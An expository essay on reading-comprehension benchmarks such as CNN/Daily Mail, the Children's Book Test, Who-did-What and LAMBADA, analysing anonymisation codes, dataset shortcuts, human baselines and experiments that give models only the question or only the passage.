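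The 8.5 points may reflect the loss of ordinary information, such as whether a candidate is a name at all, rather than the value of the shortcut that the codes closed. The test books are not the training books, so the network probably had few facts about their characters to lose. When a passage has fewer than ten names, the test fills the list of candidates with common nouns. One question reads "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little", and only three of its candidates (Baxter, Cropper and Esther) are names. The others include "fingers" and "spite". Anyone can rule those out in the original, and "Mr." makes Esther unlikely too. With codes, a reader has to work all of this out from the rest of the passage.

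The larger drops for verbs and prepositions support the same point. Knowing that people eat cake and don't drink it is part of knowing English, but a reader can't use that knowledge when "eat" is replaced with a code. Measuring the drop after replacing words with codes therefore can't separate the use of a shortcut from legitimate knowledge of the language.

### When codes raise the score

Codes had the opposite effect on Who-did-What. In *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*, Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016) trained Chen and colleagues' simplified Attentive Reader on the dataset's questions with and without the real names.

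| Version of the reader | Who-did-What test |
|---|---|
| Real names | 45.8% |
| Codes | 64.5% |
| Real names, with candidates marked | 64.4% |

Codes raised accuracy by almost 19 points. Wang and colleagues offer several reasons. This network needs a learned vector for each possible answer. With real names, it has to learn vectors for a huge number of people, and some people in the test may never have been candidates in training. Codes reduce this to a few vectors, each trained many times. They also mark where the candidates are in the passage and which mentions belong to the same person.

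To test whether the network could get this help and keep the names, they added a marker to each word of the passage. The marker is a list of five numbers, all 0 unless the word refers to one of the candidates. If it refers to the second candidate, for instance, the second number is 1. They also changed the last step so that the network picks a candidate by its number instead of its name.

This version scored 64.4%, practically the same as with codes, so hiding the names was not what had helped. The experiment does not show whether the benefit came from marking the candidates or from having only five possible outputs, because this version had both.

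If the real names had given the network useful outside knowledge, which was the original worry, the version that kept them should have beaten the version with codes, and it didn't. But the filtering had already removed many of the questions that a language model could answer, so names might have helped more on the CNN and Daily Mail questions.

Either way, the codes make the task easier for this kind of network, and CNN/Daily Mail scores include that help.

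### A property and a pointer

Wang and colleagues also studied how a network can answer questions about names that mean nothing. The CNN dataset has about 550 codes, and because they are shuffled, a network can connect information with entity24 only where that code occurs in the article.

Their example is an article with the sentence "entity52 gave entity24 a rousing applause" and a question about who received applause from entity52. They proposed that the network's vector for the word "entity24" has two parts. One represents a property, roughly "received applause from entity52", and the other is a pointer to entity24. Together they represent a statement that the entity has the property, which logicians call a predication. Nobody designed the network to do this, so the structure would have to develop during training. The two parts need not occupy separate stretches of the vector, since both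 could be spread over all of its numbers.

The proposal leads to a prediction that they could check. Chen and colleagues' reader scores a candidate $a$ by multiplying the attention-weighted sum of the article's word vectors, $r = \sum_t s_t\, y_t$, by that candidate's learned vector, $W_a$. If $W_a$ matches only the pointer to $a$, the product $W_a \cdot y_t$ should be some fixed positive number $\kappa$ wherever $a$ occurs in the article, and about 0 everywhere else. In that case,

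$$W_a \cdot r = \sum_t s_t \,(W_a \cdot y_t) \approx \kappa \sum_{t \in R(a)} s_t,$$

where $R(a)$ is the set of positions at which $a$ occurs. The network would simply be adding up the attention on all the mentions of each name. Kadlec and colleagues designed their Attention Sum Reader to do exactly this.

On the CNN validation questions, the product averaged 10.66 over the 222,001 positions where the candidate occurred and −0.57 over the 93 million where it did not. It fell to 2.32 one word to either side of a mention.

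The question's vector should contain a property but no pointer, because the question's entity is missing. Wang and colleagues checked this with the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The question's vector had an average cosine of −0.03 with the candidates' learned vectors and 0.22 with the article's vectors at the positions of names.

These measurements are strong evidence for the pointer but much weaker evidence about what the property is. They would look the same whether the property was as meaningful as "received applause" or as shallow as "comes soon after the word *gave*". A network with this structure has a sensible way to keep track of who is who, but it may still be matching words.

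### Clues that survive the codes

Adding up the attention on each name's mentions also favours names that occur often. Suppose a network gives two mentions of one person weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and the only mention of another person a weight of 0.4. The network chooses the first person, whose weights total 0.5, although the mention with the highest weight is of the second.

Codes even make it easier to count names, because "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" become the same code.

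The same is true of ruling out names that are already in the question. This raised the score of Hermann and colleagues' counting baseline by about six points, but it helps a better system less. When Hill and colleagues applied it to their memory network on CNN, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.4% on the test questions but only from 63.4% to 63.5% on the validation questions. For a combination of several such networks, accuracy rose by 1.0 and 1.3 points, so ruling out these names probably helps a little.

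The order in which names appear is another clue. Chen and colleagues replaced the random numbering with numbering by first appearance, making the first name @entity1, the second @entity2 and so on. A low number now meant an early mention, and news articles tend to introduce their main subjects early. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.6% on CNN and from 76.0% to 76.6% on the Daily Mail, and the network learned faster.

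The gain on CNN is about 29 questions, which could be chance. On the Daily Mail's much larger test set, the gain is about 320 questions, so it is probably real. Position may not fully explain it, because after renumbering, almost every article contains the low-numbered codes and the network trains on them more often.

Wang and colleagues gave their coded version of the reader several such clues directly, including frequency and position, similar to the features in Chen and colleagues' classifier. Accuracy on Who-did-What rose from 64.5% to 69.2%. A better program for finding the names seems to account for about two of those points. The remaining gain is still notable because the filtering had made frequency and position useless on their own.

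### What the codes hide

The coreference program's mistakes become part of the test. In the article where it gave Kate Middleton and the Duchess of Cambridge different codes, the question is "X and ent7 have a son, ent42". The article mentions "the former ent15" at the start, but later describes ent81 as having a husband, ent7, and a son, ent42. The Attentive Reader chose ent81, which is the better answer based on the coded article, but the answer key has ent15.

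A person reading the original text could see that both names fit, but nobody can correct the mistake from the codes, because nothing in them shows that ent15 and ent81 might be the same woman.

The codes also hide what kind of thing a name stands for. One question says that suspected militants raided a village "in X", and the article places the village in "northeast ent64's ent24". The village is in both ent64 and ent24. The Attentive Reader chose ent24, the smaller area, but the answer key has ent64. In the question about the car bomb, it chose the province when the key had the city. Always choosing the larger place, or always the smaller, would therefore get one of the two questions wrong.

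Restoring the names wouldn't remove this ambiguity, but it would help a reader guess well. Someone writing a one-line summary for an international audience will probably name a country that readers have heard of rather than one of its regions. Guessing this takes knowledge of the world and of how people write, which the codes were designed to make useless.

Chen and colleagues thought codes were necessary to make systems use the passage. But they also wrote, without measuring the effect, that codes make the task much harder for people and occasionally impossible.

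Anonymising text can also remove useful information outside reading tests. When researchers use language models to predict financial events from old documents, the models may have learned the outcomes in training, and one remedy is to hide the names and numbers. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues used language models to predict downgrades of companies' credit ratings. Predictions from the original texts were significantly better than those from the anonymised ones. They concluded that the difference came from information lost in anonymisation, not from the model's prior exposure to the outcomes.

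Codes don't always hide who a text is about, either. One CNN article reports that ent164 "counted to infinity" twice and is a martial-arts star who has just turned 75. Many people would recognise Chuck Norris from the jokes. An article that begins "if you feel a ripple in the force today" is plainly about Star Wars. The networks of 2015 learned only from the coded articles, so they could hardly have made these connections, but a model trained on much of the web might.

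### Invented names instead of codes

Researchers who want to separate reading from memory in today's language models often use invented names, which can keep much of the information that a code removes. In *SynthWorlds* (2025), Gu, Bhat and colleagues built two matching collections of documents, one about real people and places and one in which Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. The University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, so a reader can still see that it is a university and which city it is named after.

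The advantage of real names was the difference between a model's scores on the two collections. In one task, the models had to combine facts from several documents to answer a question, and in the other, they had to navigate from one page to another by following links. Letting the models consult the documents reduced the advantage but did not eliminate it.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten fictitious versions of every article. They replaced numbers and dates as well as names, with rules to keep totals correct and events in order. All nine models they tested did worse on the fictitious versions. On questions that needed reasoning and whose answers changed with the replacements, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. On questions whose answer was stated in the text,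 which are closest to the CNN questions, it fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points, but the drop was statistically significant for only six of the models.

Replacing only some of the names and numbers can reduce accuracy more than replacing them all. In the models for which Tighidet and colleagues describe the trend in detail, accuracy fell until about half had been replaced, then partly recovered as more were. A half-altered article contains false statements about things the model still recognises. *WHODUNIT* (2025) deliberately creates this kind of conflict by giving all the characters in one version of its old detective stories names from the Harry Potter books.

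Changing names can affect accuracy much more on stories than on encyclopedia articles. Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, tested three language models on six sets of questions about characters in novels, films and television series. Giving the characters names from a different culture, such as Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang for Sheldon and Amy, reduced accuracy by as much as 45%. One task is to identify who is speaking in a television script, which a model that remembers the script can do without working anything out. The new names changed people's accuracy by at most 2.2 points, so unfamiliar names do human readers little harm as long as they still look like names.

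Jiang and Ferraro also replaced the names in passages with codes such as P0 and P1, with other names from the same culture, or with names from a different culture, then asked the models which book, film or series each passage came from. Names from a different culture made the source hardest to identify for all three models, so codes like those in CNN/Daily Mail were not the best way to keep a model from recognising a text.

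A more recent test found a smaller effect. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether language models can recognize mock politeness, using 508 multiple-choice questions about 170 scenes. Renaming the characters lowered the accuracy of four models by an average of 3.54 to 9.74 points, but did not lower the accuracy of a model trained specifically for the task.

Some of these losses may not come from memory. *CineSubBench* (2026), a test based on film subtitles, points out that a new name can also change clues about gender and culture, how common the name is, and how the model splits it into pieces. The drop measures the combined effect of these changes.

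Tighidet and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of memory in the models' mistakes. A model that ignored the fictitious article and answered from memory would give the real answer, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched it. So the models were not simply reciting remembered facts when the article contradicted those facts. They may still have answered from memory with the original articles, where the remembered answer matches the text.

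## Does the Children's Book Test need the story?

When people saw only the sentence with the gap and the ten candidates, they chose the right name 52.0% of the time and the right verb 71.6% of the time. Reading the story first helped them a lot with names, less with common nouns and verbs, and hardly at all with prepositions. Without using the story, language models did better than people on prepositions.

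### Twenty sentences and a gap

Hill and colleagues designed the test for language models, working mostly at Facebook AI Research. The usual score for a language model averages over every word in a text, so common words such as "on" and "the" count for more than the rarer words that carry most of the meaning. The researchers wanted to score different kinds of word separately and to find out whether a model used earlier sentences to predict them.

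The Children's Book Test uses children's books because they have a clear narrative. Of the 108 books, 98 were for training, five for validation and five for testing. A program took runs of 21 consecutive sentences from the chapters and removed a word from the last sentence of each. The passages average about 450 words.

Software labelled the words and sorted the questions by whether the missing word was a name, common noun, verb or preposition. It then picked nine wrong candidates at random from words of the same class in the passage. Nobody checked whether these made sense in the gap, whereas MCTest's writers had to think of reasonable wrong answers.

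Hill and colleagues' example is about Esther, a new teacher. Mr. Baxter warns her that Mr. Cropper is against women teachers and will secretly back the boys who misbehave. The next day, Cropper drives her home and is charming, and Esther feels relieved. The question is "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little", and the answer is Baxter.

This is a good test of reading. The reader has to infer who gave the warning from a later sentence about Baxter's private doubts. Choosing the most frequent name gives the wrong answer, because Cropper's name occurs four times and Baxter's only once.

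The candidates make the question much easier. The passage has so few names that the other seven candidates are common nouns, and someone who had never seen the story would have an even chance of choosing Baxter over Cropper.

### With and without the story

A language model answers by putting each candidate into the gap and choosing the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. If the gap is the $k$-th of $l$ words in the sentence $q$, and $C$ is the set of candidates, the answer is

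$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; p(q_1, \dots, q_{k-1}, c, q_{k+1}, \dots, q_l).$$

Hill and colleagues trained an LSTM language model on the 98 training books and tested it with and without the twenty sentences of story. They gave people the same two versions of the task.

| Missing word | People, sentence only | People, with story | LSTM, sentence only | LSTM, with story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
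| Name | 52.0% | 81.6% | 40.8% | 41.8% |
| Common noun | 64.4% | 81.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Verb | 71.6% | 82.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Preposition | 67.6% | 70.8% | 80.2% | 79.1% |

The story raised people's accuracy on names by almost 30 points but the LSTM's by only one. The story therefore contained useful information that the LSTM failed to use. Hill and colleagues suggest that such networks have trouble retaining information over a text that long.

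The LSTM predicted verbs and prepositions about as well without the story. Even a much simpler model, based on counts of sequences of up to five words, scored 77.8% on verbs and 76.8% on prepositions from the sentence alone.

Oddly, a model beat native speakers at choosing prepositions. Hill and colleagues suspect that several candidates are often correct and that people prefer a less common one than the author used. A model that favours the common choice would then score higher without understanding more. For verbs, they suggest that the models had learned which verbs children's books use, while people were misled by knowing other kinds of writing. They add in a footnote that it might have been fairer to make the human participants read the 98 training books first.

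Later researchers mostly dropped verbs and prepositions. Dhingra and colleagues did so because simple language models had already reached the human level on them. That was a sensible reason, but the story can still help with verbs. Hill and colleagues call the wider context unimportant for verbs, yet it raised people's accuracy on them by 11 points, too much to put down to chance.

### How many of the names depend on the story?

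People chose the right name from the sentence alone 52.0% of the time. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) found that a neural network without a usable story did about as well, at 50.6%. These scores don't necessarily mean that half of the questions about names can be answered without the story.

That conclusion is too strong, because much of people's score without the story comes from seeing the list of candidates. Nobody could produce the name "Baxter" from the sentence about exaggeration without that list. If every question came down to two plausible names, as this one does, people would score 50% by guessing, even though every question needed the story. The share of questions that need the story must be higher than the 30 points people gained, but the scores can't show how much higher.

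The older shortcut of word matching works badly on the Children's Book Test. The sliding window that had found more than half of the answers in MCTest scored 16.8% on names, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. The word-distance method scored 39.8%, compared with 50.9% on CNN, even though CNN has more candidates. A CNN bullet point restates something in the article, so a program can look for the matching sentence, whereas the next sentence of a story usually reports something new.

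### Memories of five words

Hill and colleagues got much better results on names with a memory network, which stores pieces of the passage separately and compares each one with the question. In their best version, each piece is a five-word window containing one occurrence of a candidate and the two words on either side. The network shortens the question to the same window around the gap, so for the Baxter question it uses only "that Mr. ___ had exaggerated".

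The network turns the window around the gap into a vector $q$ and each stored window into a vector $c_i$. A word has different vectors for different positions in the window, so "had" just after the gap is not the same as "had" two words later. The network then calculates a weight for each stored window and adds up the weights for each candidate $w$:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(c_i^\top q)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j^\top q)}, \qquad \text{score}(w) = \sum_{i \in R(w)} \alpha_i,$$

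where $R(w)$ is the set of windows centred on $w$. The candidate with the highest score is the answer.

To learn good weights, the network has to know which window it should have chosen, and nobody had marked the right ones. Hill and colleagues got round this with a method they call self-supervision:

1. The correct answer is known during training, so the network assumes that the right window is one of those centred on it.
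2. If there are several, it takes the one that already has the highest score.
3. If a window centred on a wrong candidate scores higher still, the network adjusts its vectors to favour the chosen one.

Without self-supervision, the network blends all the windows into a weighted average during training, much as the Attentive Reader blends the words of an article. Hill and colleagues also tried storing single words or whole sentences:

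| What the network stores | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a simpler network that has only the words around the gap) | 40.2% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 67.0% |
| Single words | 43.1% | 56.2% | 79.8% | 76.4% |
| Five-word windows | 49.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 67.4% |
| Five-word windows, self-supervised | 66.6% | 63.0% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| Whole sentences | 31.8% | 30.5% | 50.2% | 32.6% |

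"The Goldilocks Principle" is so named because the best size of memory seemed to lie between a word and a sentence, but the evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. Most of the best network's lead comes from self-supervision, which was used only with windows. Without it, windows beat single words by six points on names but were slightly worse on common nouns. Whole sentences did worse than no story at all, which suggests that the network represented sentences badly, since sentences contain everything the windows do.

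The network scored 66.6% on names while using the story only as scattered snippets. Storing these snippets, or windows, raised accuracy by about 26 points, so the story does matter. In the Baxter story, the relevant windows include "that Mr. Cropper would carry" and "Mr. Baxter privately had". Neither has anything to do with the warning, so if the network chose Baxter, it can't have been because he gave it.

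Snippets can still show that one candidate is a man with a title, that another is a place, or that a third has just been speaking. Adding up the weights also favours characters who appear often, and always choosing the passage's most frequent candidate scores 33.5% on names. A system can therefore get about two thirds of the names right without following the plot.

Later networks that processed the whole passage did better. The best version of Dhingra and colleagues' Gated-Attention Reader reached 74.9% on names and 70.7% on common nouns. It used an extra feature that marks every word of the story that also occurs in the question. Without this feature, accuracy was 71.4% on names and 68.0% on common nouns. The feature did not help on CNN, and Dhingra and colleagues think such features matter less when there are more training questions.

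### Fifteen people and five books

The human scores come from 15 people, who between them answered 250 of the 2,500 test questions in each of the four classes, in both versions. Different people saw the two versions of a question. The 2,000 answers apparently include only one for each question in each version, so there is no way to check how often two people would have agreed.

A score of 81.6% on 250 answers has a 95% margin of error of about 4.8 points. The true margin is probably wider, because each person answered well over a hundred questions and a few careless participants could have lowered the average. The 30-point gain on names is far too large for this to matter. The gain on prepositions, from 67.6% to 70.8%, is only eight answers and could easily be due to chance.

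The small number of test books is a separate problem. The model that counts five-word sequences scored 48.1% on names in the validation books but only 39.0% in the test books, although the questions were made in the same way. The LSTM's score with the story fell by a similar amount, from 51.2% to 41.8%. Each set has thousands of questions, so chance in picking them can't explain such gaps. Some books are harder than others, and a different five test books might have given noticeably different scores. Comparing a system's validation score with the human score is also unfair, because people answered only questions from the test books.

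### Sixty times more questions

Making more cloze questions from old books takes almost no work. In *Embracing data abundance*, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016) applied the Children's Book Test procedure to thousands of Project Gutenberg books to make BookTest. It has 14.1 million training questions whose missing words are names or common nouns, more than 60 times as many as the Children's Book Test has for those two classes. They left out every edition of the books in the original validation and test sets so they could train on BookTest and still use the original test.

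They trained the Attention Sum Reader, which all three had helped to design, on the new questions:

| System | Names | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Memory network with self-supervised windows | 66.6% | 63.0% |
| Attention Sum Reader | 68.6% | 63.4% |
| EpiReader | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| Attention Sum Reader trained on BookTest | 76.2% | 80.8% |
| Five such readers combined | 78.4% | 83.7% |
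| People with the story | 81.6% | 81.6% |

Training on more data raised a single Attention Sum Reader's score by 7.6 points on names and 17.4 on common nouns. When Bajgar and colleagues wrote, better designs trained on the original questions had beaten the best ensemble of these readers by only one or two points.

The extra books couldn't have taught the network anything about the characters in the test stories. They could have taught it more about how English nouns are used, which may be why its scores improved so much more on nouns than on names. People who answered without the story had also found nouns easier than names. But the network may also have become better at using the passage, and the scores don't separate this from better knowledge of nouns.

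The kind of book mattered as well as the number. When Bajgar and colleagues trained the reader on a part of BookTest no larger than the original training set, its accuracy on the original test was around 10% lower than when they trained it on the original questions. Both sets were made from Project Gutenberg books by the same method, but BookTest was not limited to children's books.

The combined readers scored 83.7% on common nouns, above the published human score of 81.6%. The 2.1-point lead is well within the human score's margin of error, so it does not show that the system was better than people.

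### Questions the machine got wrong

Bajgar and colleagues doubted that the system had reached the limit, so they ran a small study. They took 50 name questions and 50 noun questions from the validation set, all of which the combined readers had answered wrongly. Ten people from their laboratory, none a native English speaker, each answered a different share of the questions. They had unlimited time and knew that a machine had failed on every question, which was meant to motivate them.

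People correctly answered 66% of the name questions and 82% of the noun questions that the machine had got wrong, so the machine still had plenty of room to improve.

The study also suggests that the original human score for nouns, 81.6%, was too low. People got 82% of the noun questions that the machine missed, so if the original score were right, they would do no better on the questions that the machine could answer. That is hard to believe, since some questions are presumably harder for everybody. But the 82% comes from only 50 questions and could be off by more than ten points. The 66% on names fits the original score for names well enough.

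Bajgar and colleagues also calculated that a system would score over 92% on names and over 96% on nouns if it was right whenever either the machine or a person was right. These are not human scores, because they tested people only on questions that the machine got wrong.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues nevertheless took their figures for human performance from Bajgar and colleagues rather than from the "much lower estimates from the original paper". They presumably used the combined figures, which no group of people had achieved. GPT-2, a language model, scored higher on both classes than any earlier system.

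### Is guessing the next word comprehension?

The *NewsQA* paper objects that the Children's Book Test measures word prediction. It argues that comprehension is probably necessary to predict the words but "may be insufficient", and that other mechanisms may matter more. It raises the same objection to BookTest, but accepts that the gains from more data were impressive.

The objection has some force because a question about a text normally has an answer that the reader can deduce from the text, and Bajgar and colleagues themselves describe comprehension tests this way. But the earlier part of a story doesn't determine its next sentence. The author could have written that Esther felt relieved and then changed the subject, or used "manner" where a reader expected "opinion". People miss almost a fifth of the names and nouns even with the story, and some of those misses may be reasonable guesses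 that differ from the author's choice.

Hill and colleagues, however, presented the test as a measure of how well language models use a wider context to predict different kinds of word. They thought this would indicate how coherent a model's output might be in translation or dialogue. For that purpose, prediction is the right thing to measure. The test also exposed a weakness in the LSTM, which gained almost nothing from the twenty sentences of context that helped people greatly.

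This reply is a better defence of the original paper than of the way others used the test. Researchers who listed its scores beside those for CNN/Daily Mail as evidence of progress in reading needed some reason to think that a higher score meant better comprehension. Some questions, such as the one about Baxter, require comprehension. But Hill and colleagues did not sort their questions by what a reader has to understand, so a system's overall score doesn't show whether it can answer those questions or only the easier ones.

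### LAMBADA: keeping only the words that need the passage

LAMBADA, another test of word prediction, came out in June 2016, the same month as SQuAD. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) criticised the Children's Book Test because nobody had checked that its questions needed the wider story. They estimated from Hill and colleagues' human scores that only a small portion did. They don't mention how much the list of candidates helps a person who sees only the sentence, so their estimate is probably too low for names.

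In LAMBADA, the missing word is always the last word of the passage, and there are no candidate answers to choose from. The passages come from unpublished novels, which few readers or models would already know. Each has an average of 4.6 sentences of context, followed by a final sentence. In one, a couple talks about a pregnancy they feared they would lose, and the passage ends "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ___?" The answer is "miscarriage", but many other words would fit if the reader saw only the final sentence.

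Paperno and colleagues filtered the passages in several steps:

1. They ran four language models and discarded any passage if one of the models gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more.
2. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word. If the guess was wrong, they discarded the passage.
3. A second person did the same.
4. Up to ten others saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each. If any of them got the word, they discarded the passage.

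More than 200,000 passages reached the second step, and about one in 25 passed the remaining steps. Around 85% failed at the first human guess, mostly because the next word of a novel is hard to predict even with the context. The final set has 10,022 passages, which cost an average of $1.24 each, slightly more than a question in MC500 cost.

The filtering supports what the Children's Book Test had suggested about different kinds of word. Of the words that remained, 48% are names, 37% are common nouns and only 7.7% are verbs. Paperno and colleagues found that people could often guess common verbs from the last sentence alone, so the filtering removed most of them.

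None of the language models they tested got more than 0.1% of the words right. These scores understate the models' ability, because the first step had removed passages that similar models could handle. On unfiltered passages from the same novels, their LSTM predicted 21.9% of the final words. *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports that one person who tried 100 of the unfiltered passages got 36 right. So without a list of candidates, even a person reading the context fails to predict most words in a story.

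The filtering also created a new artefact. A word that people can guess only from the context has usually appeared in it already. The missing word occurs earlier in more than 80% of LAMBADA's passages, compared with less than 15% of passages before filtering. Choosing a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3%, better than any of the language models.

Chu and colleagues therefore treated LAMBADA as a reading test in which the answer had to be a word from the passage. They trained several of the networks designed for CNN/Daily Mail on 1.6 million passages whose last word had appeared earlier in the passage. The Gated-Attention Reader, with a few added clues such as word frequency, scored 49.0%, even though it was bound to fail whenever the answer wasn't in the passage. The person who had tried the unfiltered passages also tried LAMBADA and got 86 out of 100 right.

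Chu and colleagues also labelled those 100 passages by the least understanding a reader would need to find the answer. In 19 of them, the reader only had to keep track of who was speaking, and the network got 84% of these right. In nine, the answer was clearly a name and the context contained only one name, and the network got eight right.

The network did far worse where a reader had to know something about the world, for example that explosions make a noise. It got 21% of the 24 such passages right, against 88% for the person. In the 21 that depended on coreference, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, the scores were 38% and 90%. In *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding*, Cheng and Erk (2019) addressed the weakness in coreference. They used software to link the expressions in each training passage that referred to the same person or thing, and trained a small network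 to attend to the links. Their network scored higher on LAMBADA than the largest version of GPT-2, which had many times more parameters.

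## What happens when the question or the passage is taken away?

A good reading test should be hard to pass if either the passage or the question is missing. In 2018 Kaushik and Lipton complained that papers on reading datasets often gave no scores for systems given only one of the two, so they measured some themselves by training existing neural networks on damaged versions of the Children's Book Test, CNN, SQuAD, Who-did-What and bAbI (a set of artificial tasks).

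The data for the question-only model kept each question but filled the passage with random words. Because these networks choose an answer from the passage, the candidate answers stayed in it at random positions. The data for the passage-only model kept each passage and its answer but replaced the question with one from another item, chosen at random.

The passage about Okoye, the bus driver who rings Mara about her lost umbrella, still has Okoye as its answer in the passage-only version, but the question might be about who won a tennis match. The network can't use that question to find Okoye, but over thousands of such items it can learn what answers tend to have in common, for example that they appear often in the passage.

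Training a network on the damaged items lets it learn whatever clues remain. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain why training a network normally and damaging only the test items is less informative. The network may then behave oddly just because it was never trained on such text.

For the cloze datasets, the most informative results come from the Gated-Attention Reader of Dhingra and colleagues:

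| Dataset | Random guessing | Full | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 10% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 10% | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| CNN | About 4% | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 32% | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |

The full scores are identical to ones that Dhingra and colleagues had published, so Kaushik and Lipton probably copied them. The two Children's Book Test scores were obtained with the extra feature for shared words. Without it, they were 71.4% on names and 68.0% on nouns. If the question-only networks lacked the feature, removing the story lowered accuracy by about 21 points on names and 14 on nouns, rather than 24 and 17.

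### How can a network guess a code?

The passage-only score on CNN, 38.3%, is close to what simple counting achieves. Always choosing the article's most frequent name scores 33.2%, and ruling out names in the question raises this to 39.3%. The passage-only network was given the wrong question, so it couldn't rule out the names in the right one. It may have made up the difference by favouring names that appear early in the article, a clue that also helped the classifier built by Chen and colleagues.

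The question-only score of 25.6% is much harder to explain. CNN articles have about 26 names each, all replaced by codes that are supposed to change at random. If the codes mean nothing, a question can't show whether its answer is @entity7 or @entity12. The network could rule out the codes that appear in the question, but it should still have scored not far above 4%.

Kaushik and Lipton suggest that the codes kept the network from learning about particular people, which would explain why it did so much worse than the full model. They don't explain why it did so much better than chance. There are at least two possible reasons, both involving information about the article that was still available after the article was removed.

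One possible clue is the numbering of the entity codes. In a CNN article that Chen and colleagues print, the first codes are @entity4, @entity6, @entity9 and @entity11, and in one from Wang and colleagues they are @entity0, @entity1, @entity5 and @entity10. The numbers mostly rise in order of first mention, although Chen and colleagues thought the original numbering was arbitrary. Hermann and colleagues had intended the codes to be reshuffled, but Kaushik and Lipton don't say whether they did this. If they didn't, a low number would still have marked a name from early in the article, even after random words had replaced the article.

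The other possible reason is repetition. Kaushik and Lipton don't say how often they put each candidate into the random text. If a name appeared there as often as in the original article, the network could answer by counting names. The Gated-Attention Reader is well suited to this because it adds up the attention on every occurrence of a name.

A cleaner experiment would shuffle the codes and insert each name exactly once. Until someone runs it, the 25.6% figure is poor evidence that a quarter of CNN questions can be answered from their wording alone.

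Repetition could also have inflated the question-only scores on the Children's Book Test, where choosing the most frequent candidate gets 33.5% of the names right. But the question-only score of 50.6% on names is at least plausible, since people who saw only the sentence with the gap scored 52.0%.

### Is the last sentence of the story enough?

Kaushik and Lipton make a stronger claim about the Children's Book Test. They write in their abstract that it provides stories of 20 sentences, but "only the last is needed for comparably accurate prediction". The evidence is a different network, a key-value memory network that stores the story one sentence at a time:

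| Missing word | All 20 sentences | Last sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common noun | 31.6% | 24.8% |
| Verb | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Preposition | 34.1% | 37.9% |

For common nouns, accuracy fell by almost seven points, so the two scores are hardly comparable. For names, accuracy didn't fall, but it was already so low with the whole story that it had little room to fall. At 22.6%, it was eleven points below the score for always choosing the most frequent candidate.

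Hill and colleagues had already found that storing whole sentences worked badly, and Kaushik and Lipton's results point the same way. When Kaushik and Lipton stored five-word windows around the candidates instead, the network scored 35.0% on names with the story and 29.1% with random words in its place. Even the lower score beat that of the sentence-based network with the full story.

The version with windows was also weak. On verbs, it scored slightly higher without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%), but both scores were far below the 77.8% that Hill and colleagues had reported for a model that only counts sequences of up to five words.

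The Gated-Attention Reader made much better use of the story and lost a lot of accuracy without it. This contradicts the idea that the story hardly matters, but it doesn't show how much of the story the model needs. Finding that out would require training it with only the last few sentences, which Kaushik and Lipton don't report doing.

### Two articles about one event

Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) created Who-did-What to try to fix some of the problems with the CNN questions. They turned the first sentence of one news article into a question about another, using articles from Gigaword, a large collection of news agency text.

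Each question omits the person's description as well as the name. For example, in a sentence about a meeting with "Apple Founder Steve Jobs", all four words are removed, because "Apple Founder" would give the answer away.

Onishi and colleagues then used a search engine to find a second article that mentioned the missing person and was published within two weeks of the first. They rejected any article with a sentence that shared more than 78% of its words with the question. They also rejected articles that repeated the five words on either side of the gap. These filters prevent the easiest kind of CNN question, where a reader can copy the answer from a sentence with the same wording.

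In one example, the question mentions a ceremony at which the Chilean president, Eduardo Frei, "will pass the mandate to" somebody. The passage is about Britain's decision to let the former dictator Augusto Pinochet go home to Chile. The candidates are Pinochet, the British home secretary Jack Straw, and Ricardo Lagos. The passage calls Lagos the president-elect, so a reader can work out that he will succeed Frei.

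In the last step, Onishi and colleagues filtered the questions so that four simple rules, including choosing the first or the most frequent person in the passage, did no better than guessing. They aimed to remove as few questions as possible.

They grouped the questions by exactly which rules solved them. If group $C$ contains $n_C$ questions and they keep a share $\alpha_C$ of it, the task is to maximise the number kept,

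$$N = \sum_C \alpha_C\, n_C,$$

while making sure that, for every rule $i$,

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{C \,\ni\, i} \alpha_C\, n_C \le k.$$

The sum in the second formula covers only the groups that rule $i$ solves, so the left side is that rule's accuracy after the filtering. The limit $k$ is the accuracy of random guessing, 32%. The candidate lists have about 3.4 names on average, but many have only two, so guessing succeeds a little more often than one time in 3.4.

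### Why did the passage alone still work?

After all this, a network without the right question scored 52.2% on Who-did-What. That is 20 points above guessing and equals or beats several systems that had the question. Onishi and colleagues report 51% for the two word-matching programs from MCTest combined, and 52% for the more elaborate system Wang and colleagues built for MCTest in 2015. A score in the low fifties therefore does not show that a system uses the question.

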